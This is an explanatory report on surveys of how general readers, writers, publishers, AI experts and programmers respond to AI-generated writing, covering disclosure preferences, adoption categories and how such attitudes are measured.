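# How general readers, specialists and early adopters respond to AI-generated writing

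## What is being measured, and in whom

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Few people outside research and the software industry used one until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model. People now use these programs to write emails, essays, news reports, advertisements and novels, which others sometimes read without knowing that a program wrote them.

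Researchers have used polls, experiments, sales figures and interviews to study how readers react to AI-generated writing. Their findings often seem to conflict, partly because studies use the same terms for different things. "AI writing" can mean a text in which AI corrected a comma or a whole book it generated. The "readers" may be novelists or people who rarely open a novel, and "minding" may mean disapproving in a poll or putting a book down.

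### From proofreading to a finished draft

Suppose that a columnist on a local newspaper wants 600 words against the closure of a swimming pool. She could involve a language model in at least four ways:

- **Proofreading.** She writes the column and the model corrects her spelling and punctuation.
- **Ideas.** She asks for ten arguments against the closure, picks the one about school swimming lessons, and writes the column herself.
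- **Rewriting a draft.** She pastes in a rough version, asks for a smoother one, and publishes what comes back.
- **Drafting from a prompt.** She types "600 words against closing the pool, angry but warm" and publishes the answer under her name.

AI-assisted text is written by a person who used a language model for part of the work, such as proofreading a column or suggesting the idea for it. AI-generated text is text whose wording came mostly from a language model, whoever prompted it, such as a column drafted from a prompt. A column that a model rewrote is AI-assisted if the model changed one sentence in ten, but AI-generated if it replaced nearly all of them, even though the argument is still the columnist's.

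The dividing line is based on wording, but readers may care about other things too. Someone who reads columns for the ideas could reasonably be more bothered by an argument borrowed from AI than by sentences AI has smoothed.

People answer differently depending on which step AI performs. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked about 2,000 people in each of six countries how comfortable they were with particular uses of AI in journalism. On average, 55% were comfortable with AI editing spelling and grammar, 30% with AI rewriting an article for different audiences, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author. If a poll asks only about "AI writing", each respondent has to guess which use is meant.

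### Four audiences

Discussions of what "insiders" think about AI text conflate domain specialists, AI professionals and early adopters. Domain specialists have training or a job in the kind of work being judged, such as a novelist or fiction editor judging a short story. AI professionals build, test or study AI systems. Early adopters started using language models before most people did, for any purpose. The general audience is readers with no professional stake in writing or AI, and national polls and online panels mostly reach this group.

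Four invented people show how badly these groups line up with one another.

Joan, a dental receptionist who reads two thrillers a month, is a general reader. She also uses a chatbot every working day because her clinic installed one in 2025.

Colm copy-edits novels for a publisher. He opened a ChatGPT account the month it launched and still uses it to check house style, so he is both a specialist and an early adopter. He would refuse to edit a novel that a model had written.

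Wen tests language models for a company that sells them. She understands how they work far better than Colm does, but she has no more training than Joan in judging a story.

Bettina, a wedding planner, was the first of the four to adopt a language model. She began using one to draft letters to suppliers in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and stopped using them altogether in 2024 when a client complained about the tone.

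Surveys seldom separate people this finely. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* comes closer than most because it sorts respondents by industry. In December 2025, 52% of US adults in the survey had used AI assistants for work or study, and the share was 16 to 17 points higher among people in creative and knowledge-based industries. Working with words evidently does not keep people from using the tools. But the creative category combines art, media, marketing and entertainment, and a novelist and a marketing manager may have very different reasons for using or avoiding a chatbot.

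### Early adopters and frequent users

The American sociologist Everett Rogers popularized the term "early adopter" in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. He sorted people by when they adopt an innovation. He assumed that the adoption dates form a bell curve around an average, and he divided the curve at intervals of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the dates spread.

| Category | Share of adopters | Date of adoption |
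|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Between two and one before |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to one before |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to one after |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one after |

The shares are rounded areas under the bell curve, not counts of AI users. Critics of the scheme doubt that most products spread along such a regular curve. The shares are also fractions of the people who eventually adopt, and nobody knows that total while adoption continues.

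Rogers's categories still give a rough date for the end of early adoption of AI chatbots. Innovators and early adopters together make up the first 16% of eventual adopters. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT by 2023. If every American adult eventually takes up a chatbot, the first 16% had done so by then. If only three-quarters ever do, the cut-off is 12% of adults, which the country passed even earlier. By Rogers's definition, an American who started using chatbots in 2025 is not an early adopter, however much she has used them since.

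The same survey shows that many frequent users came late. In February 2026, 24% of US adults used chatbots daily. Even if the first 16% had all become daily users, which is surely too generous, the other 8 percentage points, a third of all daily users, would be people who, like Joan, came later.

Whether someone counts as an early adopter also depends on the comparison group. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 10% of people aged 65 and over were using ChatGPT in 2025, compared with 58% of those under 30. A seventy-year-old who started that year was therefore early among people her age, even though she was late compared with her country as a whole.

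Frequent use does not imply enthusiasm either. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, found that 48% of daily AI users said they were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. Some daily users may have little choice, since 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Adults under 30 use ChatGPT more than any other age group, yet Pew Research Center found that 48% of them expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

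Chatbot users are more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% against 17%), according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). A single survey cannot establish whether using chatbots made people more trusting or whether more trusting people were more likely to start using them. The same uncertainty applies to any comparison of users with non-users.

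Rogers's term for the last people to adopt, "laggard", implies that they will adopt eventually, but many non-users give reasons that time alone will not remove. In a Pew survey reported by Gizmodo (2026), 83% of Americans who do not use chatbots said they were not interested, 76% said they did not trust the tools to give accurate information, and 14% thought others would judge them for using AI. Rogers's categories record when people adopt, not whether a practice becomes respectable as it spreads. Sociologists study that question with threshold models, in which each person goes along once enough others have, and with other theories of how norms change.

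### How many people use AI in late 2026

Estimates of how many US adults use AI range from about half to nearly three-quarters, depending on the question. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 49% used chatbots. Rutgers University's summer survey found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool. Five months of growth may account for some of that gap, but the Rutgers figure also includes people who tried a tool once and stopped, and its sample came from an opt-in online panel. The figures for daily use are much closer, at 24% and 27%.

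Estimates of AI use at work also depend on who counts as a user. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counts only people who use AI for their job at least once a month, and finds that they make up 45% of US workers. Another 10% had tried it once or twice, and including them would raise the figure to 55%. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll from the second quarter of 2026 in which 52% of workers used AI in their jobs and 15% used it daily. Research, writing and editing were among the most likely uses. In a later Gallup survey, reported in Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users at work said they now spend less time writing.

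Worldwide the share is lower and much less even. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates it at 17.8% of the working-age population in the first quarter, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. The measure covers selected AI websites and apps but not AI features inside other software, according to the notes in Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), so it misses people who use a language model only inside their office programs. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product leads. That is probably too high as a count of people, because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, a caveat that Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over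 number of ChatGPT users* (2026) traces to a study by OpenAI.

Reading AI text is more common than using a chatbot. In the Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. So at least one in ten US adults reads AI-generated text without using a chatbot.

### Four measures of sensitivity

How much such a reader minds depends on how a researcher measures it. Suppose a magazine editor has a language model draft a 1,500-word story about two neighbours who fall out over a greengage tree. The editor gives the model a three-sentence prompt and then changes a few lines of the draft, so the story is AI-generated.

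A pollster asks Joan whether she would want to read fiction written by AI. She says no, because she thinks a story ought to come from a person. This is her **stated attitude** toward AI fiction in general. She hasn't been shown a story, and she is probably imagining a clumsy one.

In May she comes across the greengage story on her phone, without a label, and reads the first half on the bus. Nothing about it strikes her as odd. **Detection** is the ability to tell AI text from human text from the text alone. Researchers can test it by watching for unprompted suspicion or by asking readers outright. If they ask outright, they need to include human stories too, since a reader who calls everything AI will catch every AI story without being able to tell the two apart. Suspicion alone is a poor measure of detection. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, about 15% of people said they often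 or always suspect unlabelled AI in the news, but their answers don't show how often they are right.

The **effect of the label**, or AI disclosure penalty, is the fall in a reader's rating of a text, or trust in its author, that comes from learning that AI was involved. Suppose Joan would have given a story seven out of ten, but gives it five after reading a note that a language model wrote it. The penalty is two points. Nobody could observe both scores cleanly in a real reader, because she cannot forget the note once she has read it. Experimenters therefore give the same text to two randomly chosen groups, label it as AI work for one of them, and subtract one average rating from the other. An average penalty of half a point may mean that everyone marked the story down slightly or that a few people marked it down severely. The size of the penalty can also depend on whether the comparison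 group saw no label or the name of a human author. In a blind comparison, no reader learns who or what wrote anything, so the ratings reflect the text alone.

Joan then reads to the end because she wants to know who cut down the tree. That is her **choice**, the measure closest to what publishers and booksellers care about, but it is easy to infer too much from it. Finishing the story took her four minutes, and she had already begun. She might not have started if the note had been at the top, and she might never pay for a novel with the same note on its cover.

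Joan has not contradicted herself. She has a view about where stories should come from, cannot tell a story's origin from the prose, thinks less of this one once she knows, and is curious about the tree. Bettina could respond to the same story in the opposite way. She tells the pollster that she has no objection to AI fiction. After three years of reading a model's drafts, she recognises its habits in the second paragraph. The note halfway down would not have changed her score, but she closes the page before reaching it because the dialogue bores her.

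## What general readers say in opinion surveys

Most general readers tell pollsters that they would think less of a news article or a book, or would rather not read it, if AI had written it. The size of that majority varies considerably with the kind of text, the role AI played in it, and whether respondents imagine finding out before or after reading. For paintings and songs, there is sometimes no majority against AI. These surveys measure stated attitudes, since respondents answered questions about writing without being shown any.

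### Finding out afterwards

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults about seven imaginary situations for *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*. In most of them, the respondent likes something and then learns that AI played a part in it. One question began "Imagine you see a painting you really like", then added that AI had made it and asked whether this would make the person "like the painting more, like the painting less or not change your views". Pew recruits respondents by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. Its results are therefore better evidence about the whole country than results from a panel that people sign up for themselves.

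| What the respondent learns | Would react more negatively | View would not change |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate used AI to help write a speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
| AI would decide whether they get a loan | 57% | 35% |
| AI wrote a news article they felt informed by | 56% | 36% |
| AI made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| AI recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% |
| The customer service agent was a chatbot | 41% | 53% |
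| AI created a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

Americans came near to a consensus only on the speech. About half would like a painting less if AI had made it, and about half would not care. For the song, the people who would not care outnumbered those who would like it less by 20 points. For the news article, 36% said their view would stay the same and 7% said they would like it more, so more than two in five would think no worse of it.

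People who reported an unchanged view did not necessarily approve of AI-generated art, though, because the question was about one painting or song they already liked. Someone who thinks musicians should make music could still honestly say that their view of that song hadn't changed. Someone who hardly listens to music could give the same answer because the question doesn't matter to them.

The speech drew the harshest reaction, even though AI only helped to write it and made the painting outright. Respondents were therefore not objecting in proportion to how much AI did. A likely reason is that the speech question was about the candidate, while the painting question was about the work itself. A voter can admire a speech and still think less of the person who delivered it. Politicians have also long employed human speechwriters, and without a matching question about a speechwriter, we can't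 tell how much of the 71% reflects an objection to AI rather than to candidates using someone else's words.

The customer service scenario also involves AI-generated text, but 53% would not feel any differently on learning that they had been talking to a program, compared with 36% for the news article. A customer who wants a refund presumably cares most about getting it. A newspaper reader has to take the article's accuracy on trust, and may feel that they trusted it partly because it had a reporter's name on it.

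Reactions also showed a large difference by race and ethnicity. Among White adults, 62% would react negatively to the AI-written news article, compared with 51% of Asian, 44% of Hispanic and 42% of Black adults. For the painting, the figures were 54%, 49%, 40% and 34%, in the same order. Age doesn't explain the difference for the painting, because White Americans are older on average and older people were less negative about it. Pew Research Center did not ask people why they would react as they did.

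### Deciding whether to start

YouGov surveyed 2,014 British adults on 19 and 20 February 2026. Of these, 72% said they would be less likely to read an article if it contained some text from a language model, and 3% said they would be more likely.

That is a harsher result than the 56% in the American survey, even though the British question concerned an article that AI had only partly written. The countries and dates differ, so the gap could have several causes. One possible cause is that the Americans had already imagined an article that informed them, and some of them must have felt it would be silly to take that back. The British respondents had not been asked to imagine this first, and people lose nothing by turning down an article they haven't read when there are thousands of others.

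People who had read AI-generated text were not much more positive about it. Among Britons who said they had read some, 73% would be less likely to read an AI-generated article and 9% more likely. But this group includes only people who noticed, or think they noticed, that a text was AI-generated. Many of them probably noticed because the article was bad, and the group excludes anyone who read a competent one without suspecting it.

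In a survey about books, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans five questions. It designed the survey with Desireé Duffy, the founder of Black Château Enterprises and of a book festival. If they discovered that AI had written a book, 61% would feel somewhat or much less fulfilled. The kind of book made a modest difference: 54% would feel *much* less fulfilled by literary fiction, and 43% by a business, instructional or self-help book. Some of that difference may come from people who never expected practical books to be fulfilling.

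The same survey covered the stages of making a book. Copy editing was the most acceptable place for AI, with 40% in favour. Only 16% accepted AI as a beta reader, meaning someone who comments on a draft before publication, and 13% accepted it for developmental editing, which deals with structure and plot. YouGov concluded that the other 60% found AI copy editing unacceptable, but that probably overstates the opposition. Respondents seem to have picked stages from a list, and a person who leaves an item unpicked may simply have no opinion on it. A firmer measure of opposition is the 28% who chose the answer that AI should not be used at any stage. (YouGov's sentence about them contains a stray double negative, but this is evidently what it means.)

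Three in ten people in Germany would read a book written entirely by AI, according to *KI in Büchern* (2026), a press release from Bitkom, the trade association of the country's digital industry. Most Germans rule out reading such a book, according to heise online's *Umfrage* (2026). Bitkom represents technology companies, which would presumably have preferred a higher share of willing readers, so there is little reason to suspect that it exaggerated the resistance.

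In the same survey, however, 79% were in favour of using AI to translate books. When a language model translates a Korean novel into German, it chooses nearly every German word, unless a human translator reworks the result. A reader who objected to machine-made wording in itself would therefore have to object to the translation too. Many Germans evidently do not, most likely because a person still thought up the story. Cost may also play a part, since the alternative to a machine translation is often no translation at all, whereas readers already have plenty of novels.

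The resistance extends to people who use AI. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reports that 58% of people aged 16 and over in Germany use AI, at work or privately. If the two surveys cover comparable populations, nearly half of these users would be unwilling to read an AI-written book or unsure about it, even if everyone willing to read one is an AI user.

### Which uses people want to know about

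In nearly all of these surveys, more people support disclosure than oppose AI. The most detailed evidence comes from the British poll, in which YouGov asked whether journalists should disclose each of several uses of AI.

| Use of AI in journalism | Share of Britons who want disclosure |
|---|---|
| Writing a news article, with no human editor | 91% |
| Writing an opinion piece, with no human editor | 91% |
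| Writing an opinion piece, with human oversight | 82% |
| Writing a news article, with human oversight | 80% |
| Creating images or graphics | 79% |
| Summarising articles | 71% |
| Generating ideas for articles | 60% |
| Proofreading | 49% |

Most Britons also wanted to know when AI had rewritten a journalist's draft. Human oversight lowers demand for disclosure by only about ten points, so most people still want to be told when an article is AI-written, even if an editor has approved it. Limiting what AI does lowers demand much more, but 60% still want to know when AI suggested ideas, even though it may have written none of the text. Readers as a group therefore seem to care most about who wrote the sentences, but a clear majority also care where the idea came from.

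Many people want labels on uses of AI that they accept, so the table is not a ranking of disapproval. The Reuters Institute's comfort figures showed that proofreading is the use of AI in journalism that people accept most readily, yet almost half of Britons want a note about it. Bitkom's German survey provides stronger evidence. In that survey, 79% of respondents favoured using AI to translate books and 72% wanted labels on books made with AI. Those shares add up to 151%, so at least 51% of respondents must have given both answers.

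American surveys of book readers give similar totals. In YouGov's books poll, 56% wanted to know about any contribution from AI, and a further 19% wanted to know only if AI had helped with at least a tenth of the content. Three-quarters therefore want disclosure above that threshold, while the remaining quarter did not care or were not sure. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises* adds that the 56% wanted the information before they started reading, and that it covered every stage from the outline to the copy edit. A tenth of a book's content is hard to measure. If a model proposes who the murderer is and the novelist writes every word, the model's share could be counted as nothing or as most of the plot.

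The highest American figure comes from Book Insights, which supplies publishers with market data. It found that 85% of US book buyers think a book should disclose whether AI was used in writing it, according to *Understanding How Our Readers Feel About AI* by the librarian Becky Spratford (2026). Book Insights published the result in October 2026 as the first instalment of a study of 5,000 US book buyers. Spratford does not report how many people that instalment covers or the full wording of the question, so the figure deserves less weight than the others. It is still believable, because everyone in the Book Insights survey buys books, whereas a quarter of the Americans in YouGov's books poll read none in a typical year and have little use for a label on one.

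Spratford trains library staff and campaigns against AI in books. The results worried her because so many people are fine with AI as long as they are told about it. She had no motive to find this, since she opposes AI, and it agrees with the German overlap.

One reason readers want AI writing labelled is that they doubt they could recognise it themselves. In Britain 59% were not confident that they could spot an article partly written by a language model, and 35% thought they could. Americans were more evenly split. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), a survey of 1,147 US adult citizens in late August 2025, 40% thought they could detect AI writing very or somewhat well, 41% thought they could not, and the rest were unsure. *Consumer Response to AI-Generated Books in a Pressured Market*, from the German market research institute NIM, also describes book buyers as uncertain, and as wanting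 more openness about where a text came from because they often can no longer tell AI text from human text.

### Young adults and the question of age

Pew Research Center found that 66% of American adults under 30 would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For a song, the shares were 53% and 26%. Other surveys seem to show the opposite age pattern. In YouGov's books poll, millennials were more willing than Americans in general to accept AI in developmental editing (22% against 13%) and as a beta reader (25% against 16%). The headline of Gerke's *KI in der Literatur*, an article for a German technology site, describes younger readers as more open to AI in literature than a generally sceptical public.

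The two American results are largely about different people, so they conflict less than they appear to. Most of the millennials YouGov surveyed in 2025 were in their thirties or early forties, too old for Pew Research Center's youngest group. Both results could be correct if acceptance peaks in early middle age, or if people in their twenties are unusually hostile.

The questions also covered different uses of AI. A beta reader comments on a draft and the novelist decides what to change, whereas the AI in the painting question made the whole picture. A young illustrator could consistently welcome the first use and resent the second. Millennials were also only relatively "more open", since more than three-quarters of them did not endorse AI for developmental editing.

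The age figures in Pew Research Center's article cover the painting and the song but not the news article or the speech, so they don't directly measure attitudes to writing. Young adults may feel more strongly about images and music because they see more AI versions of both online, or because more of them hope to earn a living from such work. Older people's answers may reflect indifference to the painting more than indifference to AI. These are guesses, and the survey had no follow-up question that could test them. The German result is harder to explain in these ways because it concerns literature and younger readers in general, but readers may be willing to try an AI-written novel out of curiosity and still think less of it.

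Respondents under 30 were the harshest group on the painting question. If young people were early adopters, and early adoption made people relaxed about AI, they should have been the mildest. These results show why researchers shouldn't treat young people as a stand-in for early adopters, as they sometimes do.

Many of the young people who dislike AI paintings appear to use AI themselves. In 2025, 58% of Americans under 30 used ChatGPT. If 66% of the same age group would like an AI painting less, at least 24% of all under-30s must be in both groups. So at least two in five young ChatGPT users would like the painting less, and the true share is probably higher. Most of those users were not early adopters in Rogers's sense, because 58% is far more than the first 16% of adopters. To identify early adopters, a survey would have to ask people when they started using AI.

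Becky Spratford reports that in the Book Insights survey, comfort with AI varied sharply by age, but demand for disclosure did not. If people wanted labels mainly because AI made them uncomfortable, the more comfortable age groups should have shown less demand for them. They evidently had some other reason, perhaps just a general belief that buyers are entitled to know what is in a product.

### Why the answers are hard to interpret

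When these surveys ask how people would react to AI, respondents have to predict their own behaviour or feelings, and the answer options are usually too coarse to show how strong the reaction would be. The British figure of 72%, for example, doesn't show how many readers an article would lose. If 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of opening an article, about 200 of them will read it. Suppose a note about AI makes 720 of the 1,000 less likely to open it. If their chance falls from 20% to 18%, the article loses about 14 readers, but if it falls to zero, the article loses 144. Both outcomes are consistent with the poll, though an editor would worry only about the second. Researchers need records of what people open, finish and pay for to distinguish between them.

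A survey also makes AI seem more important than it may be elsewhere. A pollster who asks whether AI would put someone off an article suggests that it might. In a bookshop, nobody makes that suggestion, and buyers also have the author's name, the cover, the price and a friend's recommendation to consider. An open question, such as "What would put you off buying a book?", would show how many people think of AI unprompted. The order of questions matters too, because a series of questions about AI can make people suspicious. Readers of YouGov's *Writing and AI* results cannot check for this, because the company left 61 of the survey's questions out of its report.

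In the painting question, the respondent learns only afterwards that AI made the painting, which may suggest that somebody hid the fact. Some of the 49% may have been reacting to this imagined concealment and would not have objected to a painting labelled as AI-made from the start. Pew Research Center's wording does not separate this reaction from an objection to AI-made paintings in general.

The survey questions are often vaguely worded as well. An article "partially written" by a language model could contain one generated sentence or forty. People probably interpret the phrase from their own experience, and in 2025 most Americans had no experience of writing with AI. When YouGov asked, "How often do you use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to help you write?", 60% answered "never", 18% said "rarely", and only 5% used such tools every day. The sample came from an opt-in panel and has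 a margin of error of 4.2 points, but an error of that size would still leave a majority answering "never".

Those who did use AI for writing mostly used it in modest ways. Half had used it to generate ideas and 48% to reword sentences or phrases. Only 8%, or about 3% of all adults, had sent out whole documents or messages that AI wrote and nobody edited. Respondents who take "written with AI" to mean that a machine did everything are therefore picturing something very few people said they had done. The British disclosure questions are more informative than most because each one specifies the task.

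In the same survey, people who use AI to write were more likely to have read or listened to at least one book in the past year (73%) than those who never use it to write (62%). Education and income may account for some of that difference.

Survey respondents can easily agree that AI use should be disclosed, because a label requires nothing of them. The pollster does not mention the work of tracking every use of AI through a 400-page manuscript, or ask whether respondents would pay more for a labelled book or have ever read a copyright page, where such a label might appear. Respondents also tend to agree with proposals that sound reasonable, as "readers should be told" does. The high percentages are therefore good evidence that few people would object to labels, but much weaker evidence that many would use them.

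If publishers disclosed any AI contribution, as 56% of Americans want, the disclosure could be of little use to readers. Word processors now come with AI that corrects grammar, so a large share of new books would carry the same note, and readers could no longer use it to tell a machine-written thriller from one in which a program had moved some commas. YouGov's own article on the books poll carries a notice that generative AI helped with the editing, but readers cannot tell from it whether a person or the program introduced the double negative.

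## What writers, AI professionals and frequent users say in surveys

Writers, publishers, AI researchers and programmers know more about writing or AI than most people in national polls, but they do not share a common view of AI. Far more writers use AI than approve of it. AI researchers are much more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but hardly more impressed by its songwriting. Most programmers like their AI tools, although few would trust them with an important decision.

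### Use and approval among writers

Gotham Ghostwriters, an American ghostwriting agency, ran the most detailed survey of writers in 2025. Bernoff (2025), in *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, analysed the 1,481 responses. People who write or edit for a living, such as journalists, marketers and ghostwriters, gave 1,190 of them, and fiction authors, whom he treated separately because they earn money differently, gave the other 291.

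In the first group, 61% used AI at least sometimes and 26% used it daily. The share using AI varied widely by trade. It was 84% among "thought leadership" writers, who produce articles and books that present executives as experts, but only 44% among journalists, 42% among fiction authors and 33% among copy editors.

Only 7% of the professionals who used AI published a model's text without significant editing, which is about 4% of all the professionals. That probably understates how much AI-generated text they publish, because 63% of the AI users had a model generate text that they then edited, and if they edited it lightly, most of the wording was still the model's.

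Bernoff also sorted the professionals by how much they used AI. Advanced users (15%) used it daily and for at least six kinds of task a week, while non-users (39%) used it rarely or never. Basic users (17%) and dabblers (29%) fell in between.

| Share who agree or are very concerned | Advanced users | Basic users | Dabblers | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a positive force for the profession | 57% | 45% | 25% | 3% |
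| AI-generated content should always carry a label | 55% | 69% | 84% | 97% |
| Content made with the aid of AI should always carry a label | 25% | 35% | 52% | 91% |
| Concerned that AI makes text bland and boring | 63% | 65% | 82% | 87% |
| Concerned about factual errors in AI text | 80% | 87% | 92% | 97% |

Only a quarter of the professionals thought AI was good for their profession, although 61% used it. Among users, the share was about 38%, averaged across the three groups and weighted by size. Some of the users who didn't think AI was good for their profession may feel they have little choice. In companies and larger agencies, 14% said managers required them to use AI for writing, and 19% said managers had suggested it.

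Novelists who use AI can still strongly dislike the idea of AI-written novels. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* describes researcher Clementine Collett's survey of 258 published novelists and 74 literary agents and publishing staff between February and May 2025. A third of the novelists used AI in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking things up, but 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels. Even if the other 3% all used AI, nine in ten of the novelists who used it would still be extremely negative about AI-written novels.

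The novelists' hostility depended heavily on the task, falling from 97% for whole novels to 87% for short sections, 43% for editing and 30% for finding facts. General readers also object least to AI in supporting tasks. Novelists are still protective of editing, because many consider it part of the creative work.

BookBub, a book promotion company, found more AI use among 1,229 authors, nearly all of whom had self-published at least one book. Of these, 45% used AI, 48% did not and had no plans to, and 7% did not but thought they might. Money is one likely reason for the difference, because a traditional publisher normally pays for editing, a cover and some marketing, while self-published authors have to do those jobs themselves or pay someone else. One of them told BookBub that they would rather avoid AI for images and editing but could not yet afford to hire people.

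Among the authors who did not use AI, 84% said it was unethical. Their most common complaint was that companies had trained the models on copyrighted books without paying the authors. Neither better prose from the models nor more practice in using them would address that complaint.

In BookBub's survey, only 26% of authors who use AI told their readers about it. Three-quarters of Americans want books to disclose AI use, at least when it accounts for more than a tenth of the content. Some of the surveyed authors had used AI only for research or advertising copy. Others compared it to a ghostwriter, or to books on the craft of writing, which nobody expects them to list. The remaining 74% is therefore not a measure of how many AI-written novels are sold without a label.

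The rest of the book trade is split too. Publishers Weekly reports that the Book Industry Study Group, a trade association, surveyed 559 people in North American publishing, bookselling, libraries and related businesses. Of these, 46% used AI at work and 31% described themselves as ethically opposed to it. Library staff were the most strongly opposed, and people at companies that supply services to the trade used it most. Although 98% had concerns about AI, that figure includes anyone with a single concern, such as copyright or invented facts.

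Brooke Horn, who presented the results, said that some respondents opposed AI but worked for organisations that made it part of the job, while others liked it but worked where a policy forbade it. The number of people in this trade who use AI therefore partly reflects employers' policies.

Scientists show the opposite pattern, with more approving of AI help than using it. Diana Kwon's *Is it OK for AI to write science papers?* (2025) reports a survey of about 5,000 researchers by the journal *Nature*. More than 90% thought it acceptable to edit or translate a paper with AI, and 65% thought it acceptable to generate some of the text, but only about 8% had used it to write a first draft. Getting help with sentences may matter less to scientists than to novelists, because a scientist's reputation rests mainly on results, while a novelist has little to sell besides the sentences and the story.

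### Does familiarity make people more accepting?

In Bernoff's table, people who used AI more had milder opinions on every question. Using AI may make people more accepting of it. For example, a speechwriter might try a model, find that it saves her an afternoon without ruining the speech, and stop worrying. If so, attitudes should soften as use spreads, and people with long experience should mind most uses of AI less than beginners do.

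A rival hypothesis is that regular use makes people more discerning. They learn what a model does well and badly, and form separate opinions about separate tasks instead of one opinion about "AI". A speechwriter might come to rely on AI for titles and research, but be stricter than any of her colleagues about letting it write the jokes. Attitudes could then become more critical as use spreads, at least for the tasks that models do poorly.

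The answers about labels are some evidence of discernment among advanced users. Of these users, 55% wanted labels on AI-generated content, but only 25% wanted them on content made with AI's help. Non-users barely distinguished between the two (97% and 91%). But advanced users also had a selfish reason to make the distinction, since a rule covering any help from AI would require labels on much of their own work.

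Their worries about quality are harder to explain by self-interest. Four in five advanced users were very concerned about factual errors, and 63% about bland writing, even though 92% said AI made them more productive. A medical writer who uses AI every day told Bernoff about having to check everything it produces.

Bernoff gave each respondent one score for AI use and another for attitude toward AI. The correlation between the two was 0.7, which is very strong for an opinion survey (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly). But only 13% of respondents had a positive attitude score overall. Since more than half the sample used AI, most users must have been neutral or negative, though typically less negative than non-users.

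### AI experts compared with the public

Comparing AI experts with the public can help show whether people who are more familiar with AI are more accepting of what it writes. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts, who were authors and speakers at AI conferences. Pew Research Center ran both surveys between August and October 2024. Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public.

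| Statement | Subject | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | AI in general | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | AI in general | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | AI in general | 76% | 24% |
| AI would write songs better than professional songwriters | Content | 16% | 14% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | Content | 70% | 66% |

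Experts and the public were 36 to 52 points apart on AI in general, but they almost agreed on songwriting and accuracy. Few people in either group expected AI to be good for the news. However, the experts were much more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on art.

These answers don't show how an expert would feel about reading an AI-written article, because the songwriting question was about skill and the news question was about consequences. Someone could think AI is worse at songwriting than a professional and still enjoy its songs. The answers also describe the models of 2024, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that people who are enthusiastic about AI are also enthusiastic about AI writing.

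Knowledge of AI can't be the only reason for the experts' optimism, because experts differed in their views. Male experts were more likely than female experts to expect AI to benefit the country (63% compared with 36%). University experts were more likely than those at private businesses to have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (60% compared with 39%), though the industry experts were judging firms like their own employers.

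### Programmers, year by year

Programmers adopted AI tools quickly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for them, has asked about these tools every year since 2023, so its surveys can show how attitudes changed as use spread. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the 2026 figures on attitudes come from its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The 2026 figure for use comes from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

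| Year | Use AI tools | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 6% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 20% |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | 22% |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points while favourable opinions fell by 12, contrary to the acceptance hypothesis. Unfavourable opinions more than tripled. They rose even more sharply among people learning to program, from 6% to 26%, while use in this group rose from 63% to 73%. The share of learners with moderate or high trust in the accuracy of AI output fell from 49% to 37%, although Stack Overflow cautions that a new neutral option in 2025 redistributed some trust answers.

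In 2026 Stack Overflow reported that favourable opinions of AI had risen by two points, which it attributed to increased use. Unfavourable opinions also rose by about one point, so the main change was that fewer people were undecided.

Daily users were nevertheless more favourable towards AI than respondents overall, by 71% to 62%, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The 2026 figures suggest that using AI makes people like it, while those from the previous two years suggest that people can use it more and like it less. Both can be true if the programmers who started using AI in 2025 were less keen than those who had started earlier, or if frequent users lost some enthusiasm but remained more favourable than everyone else.

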